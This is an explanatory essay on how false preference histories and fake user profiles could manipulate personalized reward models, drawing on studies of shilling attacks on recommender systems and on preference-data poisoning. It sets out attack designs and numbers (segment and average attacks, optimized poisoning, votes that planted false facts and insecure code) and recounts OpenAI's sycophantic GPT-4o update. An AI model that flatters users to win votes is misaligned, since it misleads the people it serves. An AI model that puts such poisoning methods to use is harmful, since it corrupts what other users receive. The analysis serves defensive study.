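# Manipulating personalized reward models with crafted preference histories

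## Personalized reward models and three ways a false history could do harm

A reward model is a program that gives an AI system's answers numerical scores, with higher scores for answers its makers expect people to prefer. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in place of human judges because paying people to read every answer a system writes during training would be too expensive. A personalized reward model also takes into account who is asking, estimating what that person likes from the answers they preferred before. Researchers hope this will let chatbots suit people who disagree with one another.

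Users supply the record of past choices, and they can falsify it. Someone might vote for answers they do not like, or open a hundred accounts and vote the same way from each. Recommender systems, the programs that pick films or products for people, have had this problem since the early 2000s, and researchers have studied it in detail. There is much less evidence about personalized reward models. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds fake accounts to a personalized language reward model, so much of what one can say about the danger is inferred from recommenders and ordinary reward models.

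### How comparisons become rewards, and rewards become answers

The raw material is the comparison: one record that a user preferred one of two answers to the same prompt. To turn comparisons into numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of answers a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

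Suppose answer a has a reward of 2.0 and answer b a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose a over b about 82% of the time. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding ten to both rewards would not change it.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to find rewards that fit the choices people made. For each comparison, the developers penalize the model by −log P, where P is the probability it had given to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 after a vote for a and 1.70 after a vote for b. The correction to the difference in rewards is proportional to the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 after a vote for a and 0.82 after a vote for b. The surprising vote therefore produces a correction about four and a half times as large as the expected one.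 This is sensible in a learning rule, but it also helps a liar, whose votes will mostly be ones the model did not expect.

A reward model affects what people read only through a language model. One route is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Training usually combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

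The other route, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The system samples several answers to a prompt, say eight, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the one with the highest score. This suits personalization because a change in one user's rewards takes effect at the next prompt, with no retraining. It also limits the harm a misled reward model can do, because the system can show a harmful answer only if at least one of the eight is harmful. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since it changes which answers the language model tends to write.

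### Adding the user

People disagree about answers. A single reward model that has to fit all of them averages over the conflict and ends up biased toward the majority, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. The remedy is to let the reward depend on the user u as well as on the prompt x and the answer y. We then write r(x, y, u), and the formula becomes

P(u prefers a to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u)).

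For a prompt with one safe answer and one harmful one, the safety margin is the reward of the safe answer minus the reward of the harmful answer. Suppose the margin for a certain user is 1.5, and a false record of that user's tastes lowers it to −0.5. A system that picks the highest-scoring answer will now show this user the harmful answer instead of the safe one whenever both are available, even though neither the answers nor the general public's preferences have changed.

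The model's information about u comes mostly from the preference history, which is all the comparisons or votes stored for that user. This history is usually short. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Adapts to Any* that a separate model trained on one person's few comparisons overfits, matching those comparisons but failing on new ones, while a model trained on everyone's pooled votes misses individual preferences. Proposed designs address this by sharing most of the model among users and adjusting a small part of it, or only its input, for each user.

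Collaborative filtering, an old idea from recommender systems, predicts what a person will like from the records of people who resemble them. If you and a few thousand strangers rated the same ten films highly, and most of those strangers also loved an eleventh, the system will suggest the eleventh to you. It doesn't need descriptions of the films or of what you enjoy about them. A common mathematical version treats everyone's ratings as the product of a few underlying tastes, learns those tastes from all users together, and then estimates each user's mixture of them. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach directly to language models. It learns a small set of shared scoring functions, called basis rewards, and gives each person a set of user weights that determine how much each function counts.

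This method works by treating strangers' records as evidence about you, and fake profiles exploit that. A fake profile is an account that someone creates to carry a crafted history, which is a preference history written to mislead the model. An attacker can change what you see without touching your account if they can create profiles that seem similar to yours. Accounts are often easy to create, and the system has no information about its users beyond what they click. Recommender researchers have studied in detail what such profiles look like in practice and how many an attack needs.

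The danger takes three forms, according to who writes the false history and who suffers for it.

### A user who misleads the model about themselves

The simplest attacker wants harmful answers for their own use. They repeatedly vote for the riskier answer over the cautious one, hoping to turn their own safety margin negative. They see the answers but almost never the reward model's scores. They write the prompts and cast the votes, but in an ordinary chatbot the language model writes the answers they vote on.

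*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) starts from that last restriction and studies a shared, unpersonalized model that learns from user votes. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model always writes the text. This still leaves the attacker a good deal of indirect control, because they can word a prompt so that the model gives the wanted answer roughly half the time, and then reward that answer when it appears. Hillel and colleagues also point out that earlier work on poisoned preference data typically assumed an attacker who controls both the question and the answer. A chatbot user has much less control than that, so damage figures from those experiments probably overstate what a user could do with only prompts and votes.

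The value of a vote also depends on how the reward model uses the history. Many personalized models take a user's past comparisons as text in the input. Wang and colleagues tested such models by swapping the labels, so that every chosen answer appeared as rejected and every rejected answer as chosen, while leaving the text unchanged. The swapped history described a user with the opposite tastes, but only 14.05% of the previously correct predictions changed. The history still affected the models' predictions. On one dataset, including it raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on cues such as which questions the person had asked, and make little use of which answer won.

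An attacker who controls only the votes may therefore have little influence over a model of this type. Controlling the prompts, or getting chosen text into the history, may give an attacker more. This is an inference, because the test used ordinary preference pairs with no attacker and did not measure safety margins. Wang and colleagues then built a method that gives votes more weight, and if it works for honest votes, it presumably works for false ones too.

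In the design of Bose and colleagues, the system fits a new user's weights while holding the basis rewards fixed, so someone who joins after training and lies about their preferences can change only their own rewards. The main concern is then reach, the largest change in the safety margin that a preference history can cause. Few people may go to this trouble, since a determined person could download a model with weak safeguards instead. But a crafted history would have a lasting effect. Once it has changed the rewards, ordinary requests get the altered treatment without a clever prompt each time.

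### An outsider who writes into someone else's history

Here the victim is the account's owner, and the attacker is somebody else. The crudest method is to get into the account with a stolen password or through an unlocked phone. The intruder can then read past conversations, write prompts and cast votes, much as the user above can.

An attacker without the password can't see the history or vote, but can choose text to put in front of the victim, who then votes on it. This reverses the previous arrangement, in which the attacker supplied the preferences and someone else chose the text.

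The closest experiment comes from recommender systems. *The Like Trap* (2026) tests a feed whose users are language models that read posts and like some of them. The attacker plants posts in five stages, and likes on the early posts lead the system to show the later ones. With GPT-5.4-nano playing the users, many posts from the first two stages collected likes during rounds 1 to 100, third-stage posts reached the users in rounds 50 to 150, and final-stage posts appeared mainly after round 100. Other models followed a similar sequence, with differences in detail. Every like in such a history is the victim's own, so a check for intruders would find nothing wrong. It is unknown how far real people would follow the same path. It is also unknown whether a chatbot would give an outsider enough opportunities, since the outsider's text would have to reach the answers the victim votes on, for instance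 through a web page the chatbot reads.

Products that let people import data from elsewhere offer another way to introduce a false history. The summer 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists imported chats and information from connected apps among the data that its Gemini chatbot collects, and personalization among the uses. Google does not state that it treats an imported chat as a record of preferences. If a company did, whoever wrote the imported file would have chosen both the answers and the votes.

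### Fake profiles that change strangers' rewards

Profile injection, also called shilling, causes the widest harm. An attacker adds fake profiles to a system that learns from its users. This affects people who have no connection to the attacker and whose own histories are honest. Spillover is a change in one user's reward caused by another account's history, and any model that shares what it learns among users allows some of it.

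Bose and colleagues learn the basis rewards from all training users together, so a fake profile in the training set helps shape the scoring functions that later apply to everybody. Their training formula averages the loss within each user before summing across users, so a person with a thousand comparisons counts for no more than a person with ten. An attacker would therefore gain a great deal of weight by opening more accounts, but none by voting more often. A profile that arrives after training has no effect on the basis rewards until the company retrains them.

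The attacker sees what an ordinary user sees from each account they control, and can use those accounts to probe the system before attacking. *AlignPoison* (2026), an attack on recommenders that predict a person's next item from the sequence of earlier ones, does this systematically. The attacker queries the clean system to find promising sequences, then divides a fixed number of fake histories among them. Each sequence's share depends on how often real users' histories end with that sequence and how likely the attack is to succeed on those users.

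An attacker of a recommender system, however, can pick any items from the catalogue, while an attacker of a chatbot can only vote on what the model writes. Even so, Hillel and colleagues report that feedback from a single ordinary user can plant invented facts and insecure coding habits in a model that everyone shares. They simulated the feedback system with models of about seven billion parameters, small by present standards, and in their tests with invented entities the attacker supplied one training example in ten. No single user of a large chatbot would come near that share, although Hillel and colleagues cite other work which suggests that the number of malicious examples matters more than the proportion. Their model also did not distinguish between users, so the experiments could not show whether personalization would have concentrated the damage on a few people or diluted it.

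### What companies do with votes in late 2026

Several large providers disclose that they train on user feedback. OpenAI can train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if they have opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic may also train on feedback about Claude and stores the conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Google uses feedback on Gemini to develop its "machine-learning technologies".

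Users' ordinary behavior can also serve as votes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, collects billions of tokens of user interaction and turns people's responses into reward signals for its coding model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this lets the company ship a new version as often as every five hours. Everyone gets the same version, though Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations. A cycle that short would leave little time to detect a crafted history before it takes effect. However, Cursor runs automatic tests on each version before release, and the large batches of data it needs probably dilute any one account's influence.

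Chatbots also record individual preferences, but in a memory that the language model reads before it answers, which does not change how a reward model scores the answer. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that reads a user's past chats and writes a memory of their projects, constraints and tastes for use in later conversations. Google's Gemini can use past chats and saved information in a similar way, and *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a research project at Meta, gives each user an explicit memory that the system updates as they interact. The difference matters to somebody whose history an outsider has tampered with, because ChatGPT users can open a summary of their memory and correct it, whereas most people could not interpret a list of user weights.

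OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor do not say in any of these documents that they fit a reward model to each user. Their silence is weak evidence, because companies publish little about their training, but some of their practices also suggest that they don't. Personalized reward models generally need a persistent user identifier or a log of past interactions, according to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test collection for such models. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and user ID before using the feedback, and does not combine it with the person's other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Votes that aren't linked to a user cannot be used to train a reward model for that user. Removing the link also makes it harder to notice that three hundred votes came from one account, so any check for that has to come before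 the link is removed.

The closest thing to a deployed example is Midjourney's image generator, which builds a profile of each user's taste from votes on pairs of images and from likes. The first version, described in Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)*, needed roughly 200 of these. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* says that a profile in a later release could start from 40 ratings and was "fairly stable by 200". In *Version 8.2*, the company promised that personalization would reflect a user's taste much better, especially for people with many ratings. Midjourney does not call any of this a reward model or explain how it works inside, but an honest or dishonest user could make forty ratings in a few minutes. The first version also gave users a code they could share so that other people could apply the same personalization to their own images, which means that anyone using a stranger's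 code is relying on the stranger's votes instead of their own.

### User votes and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

User votes helped to shift a deployed chatbot in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's own account of the failure. No attacker was involved. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and, OpenAI wrote, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began returning everyone to the earlier version the next day.

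Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the votes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment. The episode therefore supports the fairly modest claim that honest votes, given enough weight relative to other signals, can help push a model toward behavior its makers did not want.

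OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those that decided on release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and launched it on that basis. But the measures it uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had just gone into training, so a model that has learned to win votes will tend to do well in them.

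OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery went to everyone at once. Manipulation of a personalized reward model would be harder to detect. If a crafted history altered the rewards for one user, or for a few hundred who resembled a set of fake profiles, the averages that a company watches would barely change, and those users would have no ordinary version of the chatbot to compare with their own.

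## How fake profiles manipulate recommender systems

Most experiments with fake profiles use recommender systems that collect star ratings instead of comparisons. These experiments are easy to run. A researcher adds invented users to an archive of real ratings, runs the recommender again and checks how much its predictions change.

Michael O'Mahony and colleagues published the first formal analysis of such attacks in 2004. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, credit them with two measures: robustness, which compares the whole system's performance before and after an attack, and stability, which tracks only the attacked item's predicted ratings. The attackers in that analysis had perfect knowledge, and their fake profiles copied the real ones exactly except for the rating of the one item they wanted to promote or demote. Burke and colleagues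 doubted that a real attacker could manage this, and much of the later research is about how little an attacker needs to know.

### The four parts of a fake profile

*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) divides the catalogue into four groups. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote, and it gets the highest or lowest possible rating. Selected items are a few that the attacker chooses, usually because a certain audience likes them. The attacker picks filler items at random to give the profile enough ratings in common with real users. The remaining items, normally most of the catalogue, stay unrated.

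The standard attacks differ in how they fill the middle two groups.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | Target item | Tested for | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the average of all ratings | Top or bottom rating | Promotion and demotion | The average of all ratings |
| Average | None | Random ratings around each item's own average | Top or bottom rating | Promotion and demotion | The average rating of each filler item |
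| Bandwagon | Very popular items, top rating | Random ratings around the average of all ratings | Top rating | Promotion | Some popular items and the average of all ratings |
| Segment | Items that a chosen audience likes, top rating | Bottom rating | Top rating | Promotion | A few of that audience's favorites |
| Love/hate | None | Top rating | Bottom rating | Demotion | Nothing |

None of this knowledge is very secret. Many sites display each item's average rating, and anyone can look up which films sold the most tickets.

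A crafted history of comparisons could have the same parts. The target would be a type of answer, such as harmful advice on some subject, and the fillers would be ordinary votes that make the account resemble the people it is meant to influence. The analogy is untested, and it fails in at least one respect. A vote puts one answer above another without recording by how much, so it has no equivalent of a five-star rating.

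### A small example with numbers

The oldest common design is the user-based nearest-neighbor recommender. To predict what Alice will think of a film, it finds the users whose ratings most resemble hers and combines their opinions. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used this version of the formula:

p(u, i) = m(u) + [ Σ w(u, v) × (r(v, i) − m(v)) ] / Σ |w(u, v)|

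Here p(u, i) is the predicted rating of item i by user u, r(v, i) is the rating that neighbor v gave it, and m(u) and m(v) are the two users' average ratings. The weight w(u, v) is the correlation between their ratings of the items both have rated, and the sums run over the neighbors. Some people rate everything generously, so the formula uses how far each neighbor's rating of the item lies above or below that neighbor's average.

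Suppose Alice has rated four films, and two other people have rated those four and the target film. The last row shows a fake profile that does not exist yet.

| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Target film | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Cara | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Fake | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.97 |

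Ben's average rating is 2.6, and he rated the target film 1.6 points below that. Cara's average is 2.8, and she rated it 0.8 points below hers. The average of these two differences, weighted by similarity, is −1.21. Alice's own average is 3, so the system predicts that she would give the film 1.79 and won't recommend it to her.

Suppose an attacker mounts an average attack by creating a fake profile that gives films A to D their average ratings, rounded to whole numbers, and gives the target a 5. This profile resembles Alice's more closely than Ben's or Cara's does, because averages smooth out individual quirks. Its average rating is 3.6, so it rates the target 1.4 points above its average. One such profile raises Alice's predicted rating for the target to 2.69, and three identical ones raise it to 3.39. If the system uses only the three most similar users, the three fakes displace Ben and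 Cara, and the prediction becomes 4.4.

Real systems have far more users, and many of these systems lower the similarity score between two users who have rated only a few of the same items. Lam and Riedl's system did this, so they had each fake user rate every film in the catalogue.

### Prediction shift, hit ratio and Lam and Riedl's results

Most later studies report prediction shift and hit ratio. Prediction shift is the predicted rating after the attack minus the predicted rating before it, averaged over users and target items. With three fake profiles and no limit on neighbors, the shift in the example is 1.60. Hit ratio is the share of users who find the target item among their top N recommendations. The same prediction shift can affect the hit ratio differently depending on the starting rating. Moving a prediction from 2 to 3 usually doesn't change what a user sees, while moving it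 from 4 to 5 may put the item at the top of the list.

Lam and Riedl reported prediction shift and a measure similar to hit ratio, the number of target films in an average user's top forty. They chose forty because half of the searches on MovieLens, the film recommendation site run by their research group, ended within the first forty results. They used almost a million MovieLens ratings, by 7,463 users on 3,404 films. They attacked 22 target films at once, some obscure and some famous, with 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles, or about 0.3% to 1.3% of the number of genuine users.

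These are the results of promoting the films with 100 fake profiles. The last column applies Lam and Riedl's percentage increases to their starting values.

| Recommender | Attack | Prediction shift | Target films in the top 40, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.8 |
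| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.5 |

Against the user-based system, even 25 average-attack profiles shifted predictions by 1.03 points and put about eight target films in the top forty. Quadrupling the number of profiles added only another quarter of a point. The system's overall error hardly changed in any experiment, rising by at most 0.023 points.

The item-based system was much less affected by the attacks, probably because of how it predicts ratings. It finds films that other users rated in a similar pattern to the target, then averages Alice's ratings of those films. Fake profiles can make the target look similar to a film she loves, but they cannot change her rating of it. Since the system ignores negative similarities, the prediction can't rise above the highest rating she gave to any of the similar films. However, a random attack meant to demote the target films in this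 system made them appear in the top forty about four times as often, which Lam and Riedl could not fully explain.

Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote in the user-based system. There, the number of ratings per film accounted for 87% of the variation in how much the strongest attack raised a film's presence in the top forty, but it made little difference in the item-based system. The user-based result is what one would expect from the formula. If only two genuine neighbors have rated an item, an equally similar fake profile carries a third of the weight, compared with a twentieth if nineteen have. One well-made profile may therefore be enough to raise a new item, which is the kind sellers most want to promote.

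Lam and Riedl repeated some of their experiments with 500 neighbors instead of twenty. The results differed very little, and the larger neighborhood was slightly easier to manipulate overall. The small neighborhood therefore doesn't seem to explain the damage, unlike in the example, where limiting the neighbors to three made it worse.

### Smaller profiles and narrower audiences

Lam and Riedl conceded that a user who has rated all 3,404 films is plainly not a person. A DePaul University group that included Mobasher, Burke and Williams therefore tested much shorter profiles. They used a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 100,000 ratings by 943 users on 1,682 films, and attacked 50 films one at a time.

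The average attack worked best with short profiles, which have a small filler size (the share of the catalogue that the filler items take up). At a filler size of 3%, or about fifty films, and an attack size of 5%, Williams measured a prediction shift of 1.7 in the user-based system. The random attack needed about twice as many fillers and produced a shift of just over 1.4. The average rating in these data is 3.6, so either shift would raise an average film's predicted rating to the top of the five-point scale. A bandwagon attack with five box-office hits did nearly as well as the average attack and didn't require knowing any film's average rating. Two thirds of Williams's target films had fifty ratings or fewer, so these figures apply better to obscure films than to famous ones.

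Demotion followed a different pattern. The love/hate attack, which requires no knowledge at all, was the most effective way to demote a film in the user-based system, and the random attack did better than the average attack. The formula explains part of this. A fake profile's influence depends on the gap between its rating of the target and its own average rating. A random-attack profile has an average of about 3.6, so the gap is about 2.6 points when it gives the target a 1. A love/hate profile with fifty fillers at 5 and the target at 1 has an average of 4.9, so the gap is 3.9. The average attack probably has the smallest gap of the three. Its fillers are randomly chosen films, each rated near that film's average, and rarely rated films tend to score low. Among Williams's targets, 21 of the 33 films with fifty ratings or fewer averaged no more than 3. A profile full of such films has a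 lower average, and therefore a smaller gap when it gives the target a 1. This may be why the random attack beat the average attack, an asymmetry that Williams found somewhat surprising.

In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues showed that an attacker can get around the defenses of an item-based recommender, which had seemed the safer choice, by aiming at one group of users. This was their most important finding for personalized systems. Their segment attack gives top ratings to the target item and a few films that those users like, and the lowest rating to all the filler items.

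The low fillers matter because of how the system measures similarity between films. For each user who rated both films, it multiplies the two ratings' differences from that user's average and adds the product to a total. If a fake profile rates the target and five horror films 5 and fifty fillers 1, its average is about 1.4. The target and each horror film are then both about 3.6 points above average, so the profile adds about 13 to their similarity (before the system rescales the total). It subtracts about 1.5 from the similarity between the target and each filler. The system soon treats the target as similar to horror films and recommends it to people who rated those films highly.

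Mobasher and colleagues tried this on users who had given at least 4 stars to any three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The target entered these users' top recommendations far more often than it did under the average attack, while the effect on the whole population was modest. The result was the same for fans of Harrison Ford. The attack was stronger against more specific audiences, but it already had a strong effect on an audience defined by only two liked films. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, reports a prediction shift of 0.6 for the horror audience in the item-based system at an attack size of 1%, or about ten accounts in these data.

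The segment attack is the closest measured case to the danger that an attacker could change the rewards of a few hundred people while barely moving the overall averages. The attacker can target these people without knowing who they are, because a few guesses about what they like are enough for the system's similarity calculation to find them.

An earlier version of the attack assumed that the attacker knew a particular person's favorites. According to Mobasher and colleagues, it worked against both user-based and item-based systems, but it required a new set of profiles for every victim and more knowledge than an attacker was likely to have. The knowledge requirement is less of an obstacle with chatbots, since an intruder who has read someone's conversations may know their tastes very well. The group no longer regarded item-based systems as a safe alternative by 2007, when *Toward trustworthy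 recommender systems* concluded that both types are highly vulnerable to specific attacks, though hybrids that also use other kinds of data may be more robust.

### Profiles produced by optimization

Each of these attacks uses a pattern of ratings that someone designed by studying how nearest-neighbor systems work. Many later recommenders use matrix factorization instead of comparing neighbors. They learn a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and predict a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In these systems, a fake profile affects Alice's predicted rating by changing the numbers learned for the target item, and it isn't obvious which filler ratings would do this best.

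Li, Wang and colleagues let a computer find them in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-based Collaborative Filtering* (2016). Write G for the genuine ratings, F for the fake ones and θ for everything the model learns. The attacker wants

the F that maximizes gain(θ*(F)), where θ*(F) is the θ that minimizes error(θ, G) + error(θ, F).

The gain can be anything the attacker wants to increase, such as the average predicted rating of the target. The problem has two levels because changing the fake ratings also changes the trained model. Li and colleagues estimate how the trained model would respond to a small change in each fake rating, adjust all the ratings in the direction that increases the gain, bring any that fall outside the permitted scale back within it, and repeat. Another version also keeps the fake ratings statistically similar to genuine ones.

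This attack matters for language models because Bose and colleagues' basis rewards are also a factorization. An attacker can write the same two-level problem for comparisons, replacing the target's predicted rating with the safety margin of some group of users. However, the solution would be a list of ideal votes, and the chatbot might never write the answers those votes require.

Other researchers have trained neural networks to produce the profiles. In *Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (2019), Christakopoulou and Banerjee trained one network to write fake profiles and another to tell them from real ones. They then adjusted the profiles to serve the attacker's goal. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, object that sophisticated attacks of this kind assume access to the whole table of ratings, which outsiders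 almost never have. Companies also seldom reveal which type of recommender they use, which is a problem for attacks tailored to one type.

An attacker can try to make up for missing knowledge by experimenting. In 2005, Burke and colleagues described a probing attack, in which the attacker makes a series of small trial attacks and watches how the recommendations change. The attack in *AlignPoison*, described above, begins similarly.

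Language models make it easier to create believable fake users. Promptfoo, which makes security tests for AI applications, describes a framework called Agent4SR in which a model such as GPT-4o simulates the fake users, giving each a consistent character, ratings and written reviews. The framework needs no access to the recommender's training data or internal workings. Some recommenders use reviews as well as ratings, so Agent4SR reviews unrelated filler items in words that suggest features of the target item, so that the system begins to associate those items with the target. Promptfoo says that this changes which items reach users' top lists, but this is a vendor's summary of other people's research and deserves less weight than the measurements above. The technique is still relevant to defenders because reward models also process text, and an attacker could put the suggestive wording in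 the prompts.

### Old ratings and well-informed attackers

Nearly all of these numbers come from replaying old ratings, mostly from MovieLens. The small MovieLens collection is unusually dense. Everyone in it has rated at least twenty films, and about 6.5% of all possible user-film pairs have a rating, compared with 0.28% of user-book pairs in a collection from the book site BookCrossing. Fake profiles need ratings in common with real users, and these are easy to get in dense data.

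Expressing attack size as a percentage also obscures how much work an attack takes. A 1% attack on the small MovieLens collection takes ten accounts. The ratings that Netflix released for a public competition cover 480,188 users, so a 5% attack on them would take about 24,000 accounts. With a filler size of 5%, each account would have to rate nearly 900 films. Aiolli and colleagues think a realistic attack size for today's large services is far below 1%.

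They also tested how much attackers depend on inside knowledge. Their attacker started with none and crawled the site's public pages for ratings, stopping after 0.5% of its users and items. The attacker then built random, average and bandwagon profiles from this data, or copied real profiles and changed the target item's rating. Attack size and filler size were both 5%, and the recommender was a nearest-neighbor system.

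On the larger data sets, every attack built from crawled data failed. On FilmTrust, a small and fairly dense collection with 1,507 users, the attacks worked with almost every method of crawling. On BookCrossing, which Aiolli and colleagues consider the most realistic of the three small collections they report, no attack was effective. Prediction shift was about one point throughout, which would have looked like success if reported alone, but in most cases it didn't bring the target into the top ten.

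This is the best evidence that the early results exaggerate the danger to large services, but it has limits. Aiolli and colleagues didn't try the segment attack or the optimized attacks. Their bandwagon attacker also had to learn which items were popular from the crawl, whereas a real attacker could consult a best-seller list. O'Mahony and colleagues (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that successful attacks remain possible with little knowledge of the domain. The two results are compatible if the attacker mainly needs the right few facts about a small or specialized part of the catalogue.

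A replay of old ratings also leaves out how users react to the attack. They can complain about a strange recommendation or ignore it, but they can also be swayed by it. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people shown a manipulated prediction tended to rate the film closer to that prediction, whether or not it was accurate. If that happens on a live system, the victims' honest ratings start to support the attack.

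The studies discussed here offer little evidence from live systems. Lam and Riedl mention at least two occasions when Amazon's recommenders were abused, and a trade in good ratings on eBay. They began their study partly because a long-time MovieLens user was convinced that people were using fake ratings to promote new films there. They looked hard for signs of this but found none.

For a personalized reward model, some of these assumptions become less favorable to the attacker and others more favorable. Votes on a chatbot's answers aren't public, so an attacker couldn't crawl them or copy published averages and would have to guess how typical users vote. That is probably easy for everyday questions and harder for the tastes of a narrow group. But attack size depends on how many people's histories the company trains on, which may be far fewer than the number who use the chatbot. If a company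 fitted its basis rewards to 5,000 users, 50 fake profiles would be a 1% attack.

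## What a crafted history can change in each kind of personalized reward model

Whether those 50 fake profiles would affect other users depends partly on when they arrive. Any account can affect others while the developers are training the parts of the model that all users share. When someone joins later, most systems leave those parts unchanged and use the new user's votes to set only that user's own part. A false history then harms only the account's owner, unless the company later retrains on it.

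Depending on the design, the user's own part of the model can be a handful of numbers, a longer vector, a piece of the neural network or a paragraph of English. This affects how far a false history can move that user's rewards, and in one design, CoPL, freezing the shared parts doesn't protect newcomers from other accounts. The experiments described here tested how well the designs predict honest votes. They didn't measure safety margins or include an attacker, so this section infers the effects of crafted histories from the formulas.

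### Histories that set a few weights

LoRe, the design of Bose and colleagues, has one of the simplest user parts:

r(x, y, u) = Σ w(u, k) × φ(k, x, y), with every w(u, k) ≥ 0 and Σ w(u, k) = 1.

The sums run over k, which indexes the basis rewards. φ(k, x, y) is the score that basis reward k gives to answer y, and w(u, k) is the user's weight on it. For a new user, the system looks for the weights that make the user's few votes most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. A user who lies in their votes can shift weight from one basis reward to another, but can't push the safety margin below the lowest margin of any single basis reward.

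Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of sum in their method, PReF, but let the coefficients take any sign and size. They discourage large coefficients with a penalty, choosing the values of λ that minimize

Σ −log P(vote) + (β/2) × Σ λ(u, k)².

The first sum runs over the user's votes, the second over the coefficients, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Negative coefficients matter for safety because they can reverse the effect of a shared function. If one of these functions happened to measure caution, a user who kept voting against cautious answers could get a negative coefficient on it, and the model would reward reckless answers, whereas LoRe could at most ignore that function.

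Because of the penalty, each repeated vote changes the coefficient less than the one before. Suppose there is only one shared function, β is 1, and every vote is between two answers whose scores differ by 1. Ten votes in the same direction produce a coefficient of 1.63, and twenty produce 2.13. If all the votes go the other way, the coefficients are −1.63 and −2.13.

PReF chooses the 10 to 20 questions that a new user answers. After each vote, it finds where its estimate of the user's coefficients is most uncertain and generates two answers that differ in that respect. A dishonest user therefore controls only the votes. But because the system chooses each question to be as informative as possible, twenty false votes here may distort the estimate more than twenty in ordinary conversation.

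PReF adds up all the training votes, whereas LoRe averages within each user, so an account with more votes has more influence on PReF's shared functions. PReF begins by putting the votes in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. Fifty accounts with identical rows would form the kind of pattern this method is designed to find, but it is unknown whether that pattern would be strong enough to shape one of the shared functions.

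Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, starts every user with the same weights, then moves a new user's weights a few steps in the direction that makes that user's votes more probable. The formula doesn't restrict the weights' signs or their sum. How far the weights move depends on the number and size of the steps, and on the number of votes, because the loss is summed over votes.

Fake profiles can also affect other users through the starting weights. In training, the system adapts these weights to some of each user's votes, tests the adapted weights on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights and the basis rewards to improve the result. If fake profiles shift the starting weights, everyone who joins afterwards begins from the shifted weights, and someone who has cast only a few votes may stay close to them. Cai and colleagues also make users whose votes the model predicts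 badly count more in training, so that the model doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes. A fake profile whose votes contradict one another would stay hard to predict, so it might count more too.

*PAL* measures distance instead of adding up scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, assume that each user has an ideal point, and that an answer is better for that user the closer it lies to this point:

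r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a(u))‖², where a(u) = Σ w(u, k) × p(k).

The points p(k) are prototypes that all users share, the weights are again non-negative and sum to one, and f is a neural network that maps answers and ideal points into a shared space. Because f can be nonlinear, a mixture of two prototypes may produce rewards that neither prototype gives alone, so LoRe's limit on the safety margin doesn't apply here. It does apply to a second version of PAL, which Bose and colleagues identify as a special case of their formula.

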